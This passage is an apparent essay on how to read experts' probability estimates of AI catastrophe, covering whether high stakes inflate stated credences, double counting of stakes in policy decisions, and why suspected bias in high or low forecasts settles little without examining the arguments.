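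Comparisons between the stated probabilities of equally severe outcomes are more reliable than the probabilities themselves. Assuming rapid AI progress, the institute's median expert gives a 15% chance that a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 10% chance that AI causes one of that size, so AI accounts for about two thirds of the risk. If severity has multiplied the odds of both by 5, the credences are about 3.4% and 2.2%, and AI still accounts for nearly two thirds. This assumes the same factor for both, which might be wrong if experts think a warning about AI is more likely to lead to action than a warning about a supervolcano.

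Severity also can't plausibly account for the biggest disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people tried to work out why they disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If both groups had the same credence and only the concerned group inflated it, that group must have multiplied the odds by about 200. Even after dividing the concerned group's odds by 10, their figure would be about 20 times as high as the sceptics', so the two groups disagree about the world.

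### Counting the stakes twice

Multiplying a loss-adjusted report by the harm counts the stakes twice, as it did with the farmer's fence. Suppose an international agreement would certainly prevent an AI catastrophe and would cost a tenth as much as the catastrophe. It is worth signing if the chance of catastrophe is above 10%, so a government whose adviser reports 20% will sign. But if the adviser believes the chance is 4.8% and multiplied the odds by 5 because the stakes are high, the agreement costs about twice what it is worth.

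The error grows with the harm. Suppose two risks each have a probability of 0.1%, but one would be ten times as bad. The worse one deserves ten times as much concern. If an adviser multiplies the worse risk's odds by 10, the stated probability is about 1%, and multiplying that by the harm makes the risk look about a hundred times as important as the other. A government that ranked risks this way would spend far too much on the most severe ones and neglect the rest.

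Inflated figures don't always lead to bad decisions. If the agreement did only 1% as much harm as the catastrophe, it would be worth signing whether the probability of catastrophe was 20%, 4.8% or 2.4%. Human extinction would be so bad that many precautions are worth taking even after a severe correction. The correction matters for measures with large downsides, such as giving up most of the benefits of AI for decades, and for choices between AI safety and other ways of saving lives.

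Double counting can happen whether severity has distorted the speaker's belief or only the report. But a speaker with an accurate credence can fix the problem by stating it and arguing separately for caution. "I think it's 5%, and that's far too high" is a good warning. Someone whose belief is distorted will give the inflated number in good faith, so asking them to be candid won't help.

Readers can also correct for exaggeration that isn't there. An official who assumes that every AI researcher multiplies the odds by 5 will turn an honest 20% into 4.8%, and will underestimate the expected harm by a factor of about four. Forecasters who expect this correction have a reason to start exaggerating, and then readers can't tell what probability a forecaster actually believes. It is better to ask forecasters for the probability they would use if someone else were responsible for deciding how cautious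 to be.

### Why a possible bias settles so little

An incentive to exaggerate is a reason to check someone's argument carefully, and the argument may hold up. Similarly, a nervous passenger may notice a strange engine noise because of fear and still be right that the engine is making it. Finding out whether the noise is dangerous requires inspecting the engine.

Readers can examine the reasoning behind Christiano's estimate without a theory about his motives. He thinks there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down, and that on the same assumption the risk of takeover is "significantly more than" 10%. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, he must think there is more than a 30% chance that superintelligence, if it arrived within the year, would lead to a takeover in that time. One reason he gives for expecting rapid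 progress is that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Readers can ask whether success in mathematics carries over to the skills needed for a takeover, and whether the companies would notice the danger in time.

Disagreement about a single step can change the result as much as a large bias. Someone who accepts the 30% but puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at 5% gets a takeover risk of 1.5%. Going from 10% to 1.5% divides the odds by about 7. If we saw only the two final figures, we might suspect the person with the higher one of panicking, even though the two people disagree about how fast AI is improving.

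Low figures need the same scrutiny. Engelmann and colleagues found that people were worse at recognising patterns that meant a shock or a loss, and an engineer whose career and savings depend on AI has more at stake than those participants did. The engineer may also give a low figure to avoid regulation or sounding hysterical in front of colleagues. None of this refutes a low estimate, but sceptics who attribute high estimates to fear have little reason to object when someone attributes their own estimates to hope.

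Very low figures also require a lot of confidence. Someone who gives a probability of 0.01% is claiming that the outcome would happen once in 10,000 comparable cases, and there are no comparable cases of building machines more capable than people. The figure might still be right if there are strong reasons to think that AI can't or won't take over. But the lack of precedent is a weak reason, since the first nuclear weapon had no precedent either.

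Selection also affects both the high and the low estimates. In the institute's 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts, including those in fields other than AI, had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Perhaps worried people choose to become AI experts, which would make the experts' median too high. Or people who study the danger may become worried because the arguments are good, which would make the superforecasters' median too low. Deciding between these explanations requires evaluating the arguments.
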